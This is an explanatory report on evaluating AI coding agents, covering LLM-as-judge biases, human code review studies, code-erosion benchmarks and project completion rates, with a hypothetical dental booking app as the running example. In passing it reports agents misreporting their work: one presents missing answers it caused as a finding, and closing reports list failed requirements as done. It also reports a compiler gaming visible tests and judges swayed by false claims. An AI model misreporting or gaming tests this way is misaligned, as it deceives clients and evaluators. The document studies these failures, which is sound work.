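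(0.45 + 0.743 − 1) / (0.923 + 0.743 − 1) = 0.193 / 0.666 ≈ 29%.

The judge made the weaker agent look better and the stronger one look worse, so a real difference of 68 points shrank to 45.

The correction needs a sample of human-graded criteria that includes enough failures. If people grade 200 criteria and find only 20 unmet, and the judge catches 15 of those 20, its measured specificity is 75 per cent. As with the 20 planted bugs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. The weaker agent's true rate would be 43 per cent if specificity were 91 per cent, but at 51 per cent the formula gives an impossible negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, as they do for a judge that is little better than guessing.

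A poor judge's results are especially uninformative when it reports almost no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that such results can't put any limit on the true failure rate without data from people, and suggests having people label about 200 cases.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for everything the judge grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, relied on this assumption when it used 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704. For coding agents, the assumption fails if one agent's mistakes are harder to spot than another's. And because the formula corrects an average, the dental practice can't use it to find out which of its 20 verdicts is wrong.

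### Confident reports, tidy code and familiar mistakes

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that one false sentence was often enough to mislead even a judge that could run the software. They gave four judges tools to inspect an agent's work, and added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40 per cent of the verdicts they had got right without it, depending on the judge and the dataset. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as requested, but still failed the work.

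In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

An agent's closing report may have less influence because it doesn't carry an expert's authority. The same note had about half the effect when the researchers placed it inside the agent's log. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure also did more damage than false claims of success, the kind closing reports usually contain. On SWE-bench Verified, false claims of success did more damage.

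The evaluator of the dental app can avoid most of this risk by not showing the judge the closing report until it has graded the app. A separate judge can then compare the report with the log. Brown and colleagues found that asserting a fault swayed a judge far more than asking it to check for one, so "Check whether overlapping appointments are possible" is a better note for the grader than "This app allows overlapping appointments".

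Tidy code can mislead a judge even when no one makes a claim about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much credit for clear names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 where a person gave 2. The dental app's `sendReminder` function had all these qualities, but nothing called it. A judge that only read the code could easily have passed must-have 6, so the rubric should name the evidence it requires, in this case an email in the test mailbox.

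Judges also tend to favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When work failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had produced it themselves. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own work. However, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97 per cent of the time overall, and the ratio probably compares two small error rates, so the problem is less serious than the ratio suggests.

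One plausible reason is that a model repeats its own misunderstanding, as the dental app's agent did when it reported that the app prevents double booking. This may also have raised the 26 per cent in Verus-SpecGym, where the model judged its own specifications. In sudo L7, the judge comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But as Heiner and colleagues point out, three Claude models took the top places, so favouritism can't have decided those places.

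### Asking more than once

The simplest precaution is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this helped on coding work, with three to five votes giving most of the benefit. Asking about several criteria at once saves requests, but with four or five criteria in one request, every model they tested became less accurate on coding work, often by more than ten points.

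Judges from different developers are more useful because their mistakes differ. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

For must-haves, a better rule than a majority vote may be to ask three different judges and recheck by hand any criterion that at least one of them marks as failed. If each judge had the error rates from Verus-SpecGym and their errors were independent, all three would miss a broken must-have only 0.257³, or 1.7 per cent, of the time. Under the same assumptions, a person would recheck about four of the 20 must-haves on a flawless app. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so all three would miss more than 1.7 per cent of broken must-haves.

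### When a judge is worth using

The strongest argument for language-model judges is that human evaluation takes time, money and specialised knowledge. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of language models as judges of software and cites a survey in which 84 per cent of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly for these reasons.

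In Peng and colleagues' study, grading 2,458 items twice and settling the disagreements took about 500 hours, or roughly six minutes per verdict. At that rate, the more than 73,000 verdicts needed for the sudo L7 leaderboard (19 models, three attempts and 1,287 criteria) would take one person nearly four working years. Without a language-model judge, the benchmark would have to use far fewer tasks or return to hidden tests, which would miss much of what it measures.

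The dental practice, by contrast, has only one app to check. A person can check thirty criteria in three hours, at six minutes each, and that time is worth spending to avoid the harm from even one wrong pass on patient privacy. For a single app, a person should therefore check every must-have that a reliable test doesn't already cover. A language-model judge can still grade the desirable criteria and suggest faults to look for.

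Judges can also assess things that tests can't, such as whether an email makes sense or whether the agent disclosed in its report what it didn't check. This is an advantage if the criteria are specific enough for people to agree on.

Consistency is a weaker argument for using model judges. He and colleagues note that models don't tire as human graders do. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that small changes in the wording, format or order of a prompt can alter a judge's verdict on the same code. Researchers who compare agents should at least keep the judge and its instructions fixed, and regrade everything if they change either.

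In both settings, somebody should audit a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Unlike the engineers in the sudo L7 study, the auditor should grade each item before seeing the judge's verdict. Passes and failures are best sampled separately, because a sample of mostly passes contains few failures to check. If an auditor checks 30 random passes and finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong passes could still be about 10 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 checks, or 30 hours at six minutes each. That is practical for a benchmark with 73,000 verdicts, but for the dental app it would take ten times as long as grading all 30 criteria by hand.

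## Judging code quality with human reviewers

The dental practice will own the app's code after the agent has finished, and a developer will eventually have to change it. That developer may find one enormous function that handles bookings, reminders and opening hours, or no instructions for restoring a lost database. Acceptance tests and browser sessions won't reveal these problems because patients can still book today, so someone has to look at the code.

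### When code quality is part of "finished"

How much these problems matter depends on what the client will do with the software. If the practice only wants to try online booking for two weeks, it can throw the code away afterwards.

| Quality | Two-week trial with invented patients | App that the practice will keep for years |
|---|---|---|
| Readable structure | Hardly matters | A new developer can find the code that saves a booking. |
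| Duplication | Hardly matters | Each rule, such as the length of a root canal, is in one place. |
| Tests | The evaluator's own tests are enough. | The code comes with tests that a developer can run after every change. |
| Documentation | How to start the app | Also how to back it up, restore it and update it |
| Security | Matters as soon as one real patient's details go in | Essential from the first day |
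| Ease of change | Hardly matters | A small change takes hours, not weeks. |

Reviewers can judge code quality better by asking who will change the app next and what they will probably change. Asking whether the practice would start using the app on Monday separated must-haves from desirable criteria, but it doesn't work well here because the practice can't see the code. It would start using a badly structured app and run into problems a year later.

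Suppose the practice expects to offer teeth whitening next year, but would pay for an extra day of programming if it had to. The evaluator therefore makes this one of the 10 desirable criteria: "A developer who has never seen the code can add a treatment with its own length within two hours, and the treatment works on every page." A company that changes its software every week would make it a must-have. Either way, this criterion is much easier to judge than "The code is maintainable".

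### METR's review of 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often people would accept code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. All three projects supply problems to the benchmark, and the study covered 95 of its 500 problems.

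The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests had rejected good work. The tests had done so for only one of the 27 problems involved, though OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests among the problems its model kept failing.

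The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they would a real one, but did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests because the agents had not been told to write any. This made the review more lenient than usual.

On average, the maintainers' merge rate (the share of changes they would add to the project) was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Both figures account for the maintainers' inconsistency.

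Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke something else, so the difference isn't only a matter of taste. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

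A low merge rate might just mean that the maintainers were hard to please. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR then divided every merge rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a merge rate of 34 per cent received an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

The division assumes that maintainers reject about a third of good changes for reasons that have little to do with the code, and that they never accept a bad change by mistake. If they sometimes do, the true share of good AI changes is lower than the adjusted figure. The human changes may not have been perfect by today's standards, but the maintainers rated them, on average, as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

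With only 47 human changes, the baseline is uncertain, and METR's margin of error leaves this out. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the 68 per cent runs from about 54 to 80. METR reports a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment, which together with the adjusted gap implies an average automatic score of about 58 per cent and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23 per cent. The adjusted gap would then be

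58 − 23/0.54 ≈ 15 points with a baseline of 54 per cent, and

58 − 23/0.80 ≈ 29 points with a baseline of 80 per cent.

So the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is very unlikely that inconsistent reviewing explains all of it.

METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after reading the reviewer's comments. It does not claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions or feedback would fix many of the problems. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is best read as a measure of older agents' first drafts.

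A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, gives an idea of how much work an agent's draft needs. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation.

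METR estimated that repairing those four would take an average of 26 minutes, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a human to do one of the tasks from the start. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the originals. METR also cautions that both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they need stricter standards than most software does. A dental practice, for example, has no reason to reject an app over how its code is formatted.

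### Newer agents and whole pieces of work

More recent agents can do much better. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests whether an agent can rewrite part of a real product, a document-editing system that kept crashing, as a senior engineer would. Human senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. The benchmark has only one task, so it shows that an agent can reach a senior engineer's standard but not how often.

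Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has graded a wider range of work by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The graders used the standard they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

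*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. The paper still describes this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35 per cent may also include the hardest parts. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. This work would have passed a test that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report.

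*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that affects model judges too.

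Much of this work was not programming, and in the October round the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of an app's code. They do show that hand grading can reveal differences that benchmarks don't. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results, but were 17 points apart when people graded their work.

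### Asking for a change to see what it costs

A reviewer who reads code can only predict how hard it will be to change, so a more direct method is to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems split into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote before, without access to the earlier conversation. Hidden tests check the program's external behavior, so the agent can choose its own design.

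One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its early code must rewrite much of it later, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can just add rules for the new languages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function *f* a "mass",

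mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it, and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the dental app has one booking function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and 20 small functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The booking function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones together have 20 × 2 × 4 = 160, so erosion is 50 per cent. The practice then hires a hygienist, which requires new booking rules. If an agent adds the rules to the booking function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 24, its mass rises to 288 and erosion rises to 288/448, or 64 per cent. If the agent puts the rules in a separate function of 25 lines with a complexity of 6, erosion falls to 160/350,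 or 46 per cent.

Agents mostly took the first route. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of runs and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding near-identical branches for each new option.

The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-maintained Python projects. The verbosity figure may exaggerate the difference, because Orlanski and colleagues measured it using wasteful patterns they had designed around code that agents write. Erosion also rose in 53 per cent of the human projects, but usually by much less than in the agents' code.

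These measures cover only part of code quality. The project's blog post, *slop code bench*, says that "slop" is an informal word for surface patterns and doesn't imply a judgement of the code as a whole. A function's length, for example, doesn't determine whether it is clear or secure.

The hidden tests also became harder to pass. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of the stages and the core tests, which cover behaviour stated in the requirements, at 66.8 per cent. The first figure is low partly because the tests from earlier stages still apply, so one uncorrected mistake can make an agent fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 was the newest model in the study, and current models would probably score higher.

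Asking for tidy code in advance improves its quality but hurts performance. With instructions to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, and each stage cost about 11 per cent more. Some of the lost performance may be luck, because the comparison uses each model's best run with plain instructions. Even with the instructions to write tidy code, the code still got worse from stage to stage in most cases.

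An evaluator can apply the same method to one app by requesting a modest change and seeing how much work it takes. The evaluator should choose the change before reading the code, then have a fresh agent that hasn't seen the original conversation make it in a copy of the app. The evaluator should record the time and money spent, the number of files changed, whether the new feature works, and which acceptance tests no longer pass.

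The high cost of a change is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In SlopCodeBench, the last stage cost 2.2 times as much as the first, but a bigger program takes more reading even if the code is good. A researcher can compare several agents' apps by making the same change to each. Someone evaluating a single app can ask an experienced developer to estimate the cost beforehand, or request three changes of similar size and check whether the third costs more than the first.

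For the dental app, the evaluator asks for teeth whitening, which takes 60 minutes. The fresh agent finishes in 15 minutes, and patients can book the treatment, but the staff schedule lists it as only 30 minutes. The original agent had written the treatment lengths into four files, and the fresh agent updated three of them. A second fresh agent misses the same file, which suggests that the code caused the mistake, not carelessness by the first fresh agent. The app fails the desirable criterion about adding a treatment, although all the existing treatments still work.

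### Can a second agent recover the design?

People have to understand code before they can change it safely. *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) uses two agents to test how easily code can be understood. The builder receives a specification and writes a program. The finder receives only the program and must answer questions about its behaviour and design. If the code is clear, the finder should answer correctly without reading much of it.

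Lin used two tasks, a small database and a small web framework, with 15 multiple-choice questions each. Six models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, served as both builders and finders. Finders that saw the code answered 96.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but finders that saw only the questions scored 97.2 per cent. They could guess nearly all the answers from general knowledge of how people design such programs, so the scores don't measure whether the code was clear.

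Lin therefore compares how much material a finder had to inspect. For each finder and task, the builder whose code needed the least inspection scores 1, and the others are scored relative to it. In runs where the finder answered everything correctly, GPT-5.5's code averaged 1.03 at high reasoning effort. The next best code, from GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 1.32, so finders had to inspect roughly 30 per cent more material to understand it.

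Lin acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how easily a person could maintain the code. An agent can search thousands of lines in seconds, and a confusing file name doesn't slow it down if the search finds the file. Finders also tended to do slightly better with code from their own model family, so it makes sense to use a finder from a different developer.

Open questions are more useful than multiple choice. In a small check with eight questions and two programs, finders that wrote their own answers were right in 38 of 48 cases with the code and 13 of 48 without it. For the dental app, the evaluator could ask, "What happens to the reminder when a patient moves an appointment?" and require the finder to name the lines that support its answer. The evaluator should also ask an agent without the code, and drop the question if that agent answers correctly. If two finders that read the code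 disagree, a human reviewer should look at that part of the code.

### Reviewing code that is too long to read

Reading all 40,000 lines would take 100 hours. Suppose the evaluator can pay each reviewer for 10 hours, enough to read 4,000 lines. Those hours are best split three ways.

The reviewer should spend about six hours on the code where a fault would do the most harm. For the dental app, this is the code that signs patients in, controls who can see whose appointments, and saves or moves bookings. The reviewer should look for problems that are hard to test for, such as a password stored in plain text or a page that hides other patients' names but still sends them to the browser.

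The reviewer spends the next two hours following one feature from end to end. They might start at the "Move" button and trace the request to the server, the database, the staff schedule and the reminder email. A reviewer who reads files in isolation can think each one is good and miss that they don't fit together, as happened with the `sendReminder` function that nothing called. Following a feature also shows how many places a developer would have to edit to change it.

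The reviewer spends the last two hours on functions chosen at random from the rest of the code. This sample gives a rough estimate of what the rest is like, which the high-risk code can't do because the reviewer chose it for its risk. If 5 of 20 random functions contain copied code, the best estimate for the rest of the code is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 49 per cent.

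The reviewers shouldn't know who wrote the code, since some people distrust anything by an AI and others are too impressed by it. The evaluator can remove the agent's name from comments and the change history, but reviewers will probably guess who wrote the code if they see only one app. Following METR's example, the evaluator can mix in some code from a booking system that its developers have maintained without trouble for years. If the reviewers reject that code too, their standards are too strict for this project.

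Two reviewers should read the same code separately before they compare notes. METR assigned each change to one maintainer, so its study can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed about the same code. With two reviewers, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

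12 × 10/6 = 20.

Together the two reviewers have found 16 different problems, so about four remain in the code they read. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both tend to notice obvious problems and miss subtle ones.

The evaluator should keep both verdicts on each point, with the reasons, instead of asking the reviewers to compromise. Suppose one reviewer would reject the dental app because the treatment lengths are in four files, and the other considers this a minor nuisance. They disagree only about how much the problem matters, and the evaluator can settle that by checking the frozen list, which classes the failed criterion as desirable rather than a must-have. If they disagree about whether one patient can open another's appointment, one of them has the facts wrong, and the evaluator can find out which by signing in as one patient and requesting the other's appointment.

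## How often agents finish whole projects in benchmarks

Testing the dental app, using it and reviewing its code take days, so the evaluator may want to know beforehand how likely the app is to pass. Other agents' results on other projects can provide a starting estimate, but published figures vary widely. As of May 2026, the best agent on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, had completed 0.5 per cent of the projects. In October, GPT-6 Astra completed 67 per cent of the freelance jobs in SWE-Clar after questioning the simulated client that Li and colleagues provided.

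### Average scores and finished projects

Some benchmarks report the average share of tests or requirements that the agents' software meets. Others report the share of projects that meet all of them, which is usually much lower. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its average score is 95 per cent, but it meets all 20 with probability

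0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To have an even chance of meeting all 20, the agent would need to meet each one about 96.6 per cent of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. An agent could average 95 per cent by building 19 out of 20 apps perfectly and one that doesn't start, or by missing one of the 20 requirements in every app. It would have finished 95 per cent of the apps in the first case and none in the second. A client therefore can't work out from an average score how many projects an agent finished. For example, the best agent on GameCraft-Bench scored 41 per cent, but that doesn't mean it finished 41 per cent of the games.

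*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Stripe Evals, a benchmark in which agents connect software to the payment company Stripe. The average score was 78.1 per cent, but only 29.4 per cent of runs passed every required check.

### Two benchmarks that rebuild existing programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 working programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent receives each program's documentation and a compiled copy, which it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way, using any programming language and design. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so the agent can run it to find out what that behaviour is.

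An AI agent wrote the tests by exploring each original program and recording what it did. Yang and colleagues discarded tests that a dummy program could pass and flagged weak ones for revision, such as those that checked only whether the program reported an error. This left a median of 770 tests per program, all held out. None of the nine models in the paper passed every test for any program.

The first complete success came within a week of the paper. On 12 May, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. The next day, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 as the leader, with 0.5 per cent of tasks (one in 200) fully solved and 13.5 per cent almost solved, meaning its program passed at least 95 per cent of the tests.

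*MirrorCode* describes a similar benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. For each of its 25 target programs, the agent again gets the documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Yet the best model solved far more of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent, GPT-5.5 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32 per cent.

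Opus 4.7 was also in the ProgramBench paper, so the two benchmarks can be compared using the same model:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the original programs | Median 8,635 lines; largest 2.7 million | 931 to 61,461 lines for four of the programs |
| Tests the agent can run | None | About two-thirds, on average |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens for most programs, with no time limit |
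| Rule for success | Pass every test | Pass every test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

The line counts for MirrorCode come from *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of an Epoch AI post.

Program size explains some of the difference. No model solved any of MirrorCode's large programs, and ProgramBench includes several that are much larger. But Opus 4.7 didn't fully solve any of ProgramBench's small programs either, the shortest of which is 212 lines long, whereas all the models reliably rebuilt small programs on MirrorCode.

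The scoring rule explains even less, because both benchmarks require every test to pass. This rule affects MirrorCode's best-known result, in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. According to a footnote, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. They therefore don't count as solved, although most clients would be happy with them. Relaxing the rule would not have helped Opus 4.7 much on ProgramBench, where it passed 95 per cent of the tests for only 3 per cent of the programs.

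Visible tests and a larger budget together most likely explain the rest. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 made an average of 93 model calls per program, far below the limit of 1,000 steps, and spent $3.81. GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls. These agents probably stopped because they thought they had finished and had no failing tests to show otherwise. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes and keep working until they pass. The gotree run cost about 66 times as much as the average Opus 4.7 run on ProgramBench, and one attempt at a larger MirrorCode program took 19 days and cost $2,600. Nobody has varied the tests and the budget separately on the same programs, so it isn't clear which matters more.

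A client can provide both, by giving the agent some visible tests and paying for a longer run. But the SpecBench compiler became a table of stored answers during a long run against visible tests. MirrorCode guards against this by hiding an average of 34 per cent of the tests from the agent. Epoch AI also copies the finished code to a separate machine before scoring it, so that the new program can't run the original one. When the researchers told an agent to cheat if it could, it failed to do so.

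### SWE-CoWork

An agent rebuilding a program can run the original to learn the right behaviour, but an agent at a software company usually has to ask people. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 101 assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each assignment uses a different real codebase, and private tests check the work.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that each assignment starts with a note of just over 200 words. The remaining requirements are scattered across documents, old chats, a project board and, on average, six colleagues. The agent has eight hours to find the requirements, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over with a report. Each assignment is an addition to existing software, and the reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files.

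| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. Astra's completion rate of 7.9 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 per cent, so its lead over Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that it is the better model.

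The large difference between the two columns is roughly what you would expect if each assignment had five or six independent parts. An agent that got each part right 63 per cent of the time would complete 6 to 10 per cent of the assignments (0.63⁶ to 0.63⁵).

The next experiment doesn't fit this model of independent parts. When Astra received all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79 per cent of the tests, but its completion rate stayed exactly the same. With five or six independent parts, the rate should have risen to between 24 and 31 per cent. Seed Evolving also passed about 16 percentage points more tests without completing more assignments.

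The extra passes must therefore have come mostly from assignments that still failed other tests. Most assignments may contain a part that is too hard for these models, or some of the private tests may reject correct work, as OpenAI found in other benchmarks. Auditing the assignments that failed only one or two tests would help distinguish these explanations.

According to Cornelißen's summary of its logs, Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. It ended 49 runs with work still open. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56 per cent concerned a requirement the agent already knew.

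Opus 5.5's closing reports listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them, or 31 per cent, failed their tests. If the 826 come from one run of each assignment, that is about eight per assignment. With a 69 per cent chance that each is done, all eight would be done about 5 per cent of the time (0.69⁸), which is close to the 7 per cent of assignments (7 of 101) that the model completed.

One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the simulated colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or take longer to reply. *SWE-CoWork* is therefore better evidence that agents lose track of requirements than of how often they would do so in a particular company.

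### Does a requirements document help?

Some clients do write down what they want in detail. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tests agents on product requirements documents, which companies use to describe a feature before building it. The agent receives the document and an existing codebase, but not the reference solution, and has to implement every requirement with the smallest complete change that fits the code. A model then gathers evidence on each criterion, and a separate program computes the verdict, much as in sudo L7.

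Whether written requirements are enough depends on the project. Complete requirements helped agents finish many more tasks in SWE-Clar but made no difference to completion in SWE-CoWork. Agents in AgentSWE also had requirements documents, but Wang and colleagues found that the strongest agent averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on programs built from scratch.

Task size may explain much of this. SWE-Clar's tasks have about five requirements each, while those in *SWE-CoWork* need thousands of lines of code in an unfamiliar codebase.

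### What paying clients would accept

A project can also pass every test and still be worse than what a client would get from a professional. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has people make this comparison. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark's 240 projects as real freelance assignments from 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation. They total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and $580 per project.

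An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the top score in July as 16.1 per cent.

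The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that acted as a demanding client. This critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. So the critic had probably approved many of the projects that people rejected.

An automated judge also accepted far more projects than people did. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models well, so it could help a researcher choose between agents, but a client who relied on its acceptance rate would greatly overestimate how many projects were acceptable.

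In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the agent's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this faked feature, which today's agents often do badly.

The agents' success rate on this benchmark stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. On MirrorCode, by contrast, the programs that no model solved were the large ones. Size seems to be a useful guide to difficulty within one kind of programming, but other things matter more across different kinds of work. Current models can finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

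### The scores together

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Oracle | Rule for success | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Documentation and a program to imitate | Original program | All tests pass | 0.5% (GPT-5.5) | May 2026 |
| MirrorCode | The same, plus visible tests | Original program | All tests pass | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2026 |
| SWE-CoWork | Short note and colleagues to ask | Private tests | All tests pass | 7.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | November 2026 |
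| SWE-Clar | Incomplete request and a client to ask | Acceptance tests | All tests pass | 67% (GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |
| AgentSWE, new programs | Requirements document | Rubrics and held-out cases | None; average score | 19.1 out of 100 | October 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Client's brief and files | Human evaluators | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |

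The amount of work, the feedback available during the work and the strictness of the final check can matter more than how clear the request is. The best score on ProgramBench is the lowest in the table, even though ProgramBench specifies the correct behaviour more completely than any client could.

The best scores for ProgramBench and MirrorCode are also old, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have had several successors. Scores can change quickly. The share of ProgramBench tasks that the best model almost solved rose from 3 to 13.5 per cent within a week because somebody tested GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30 per cent on MirrorCode. Current models would probably do better on both benchmarks, but it is unclear by how much.

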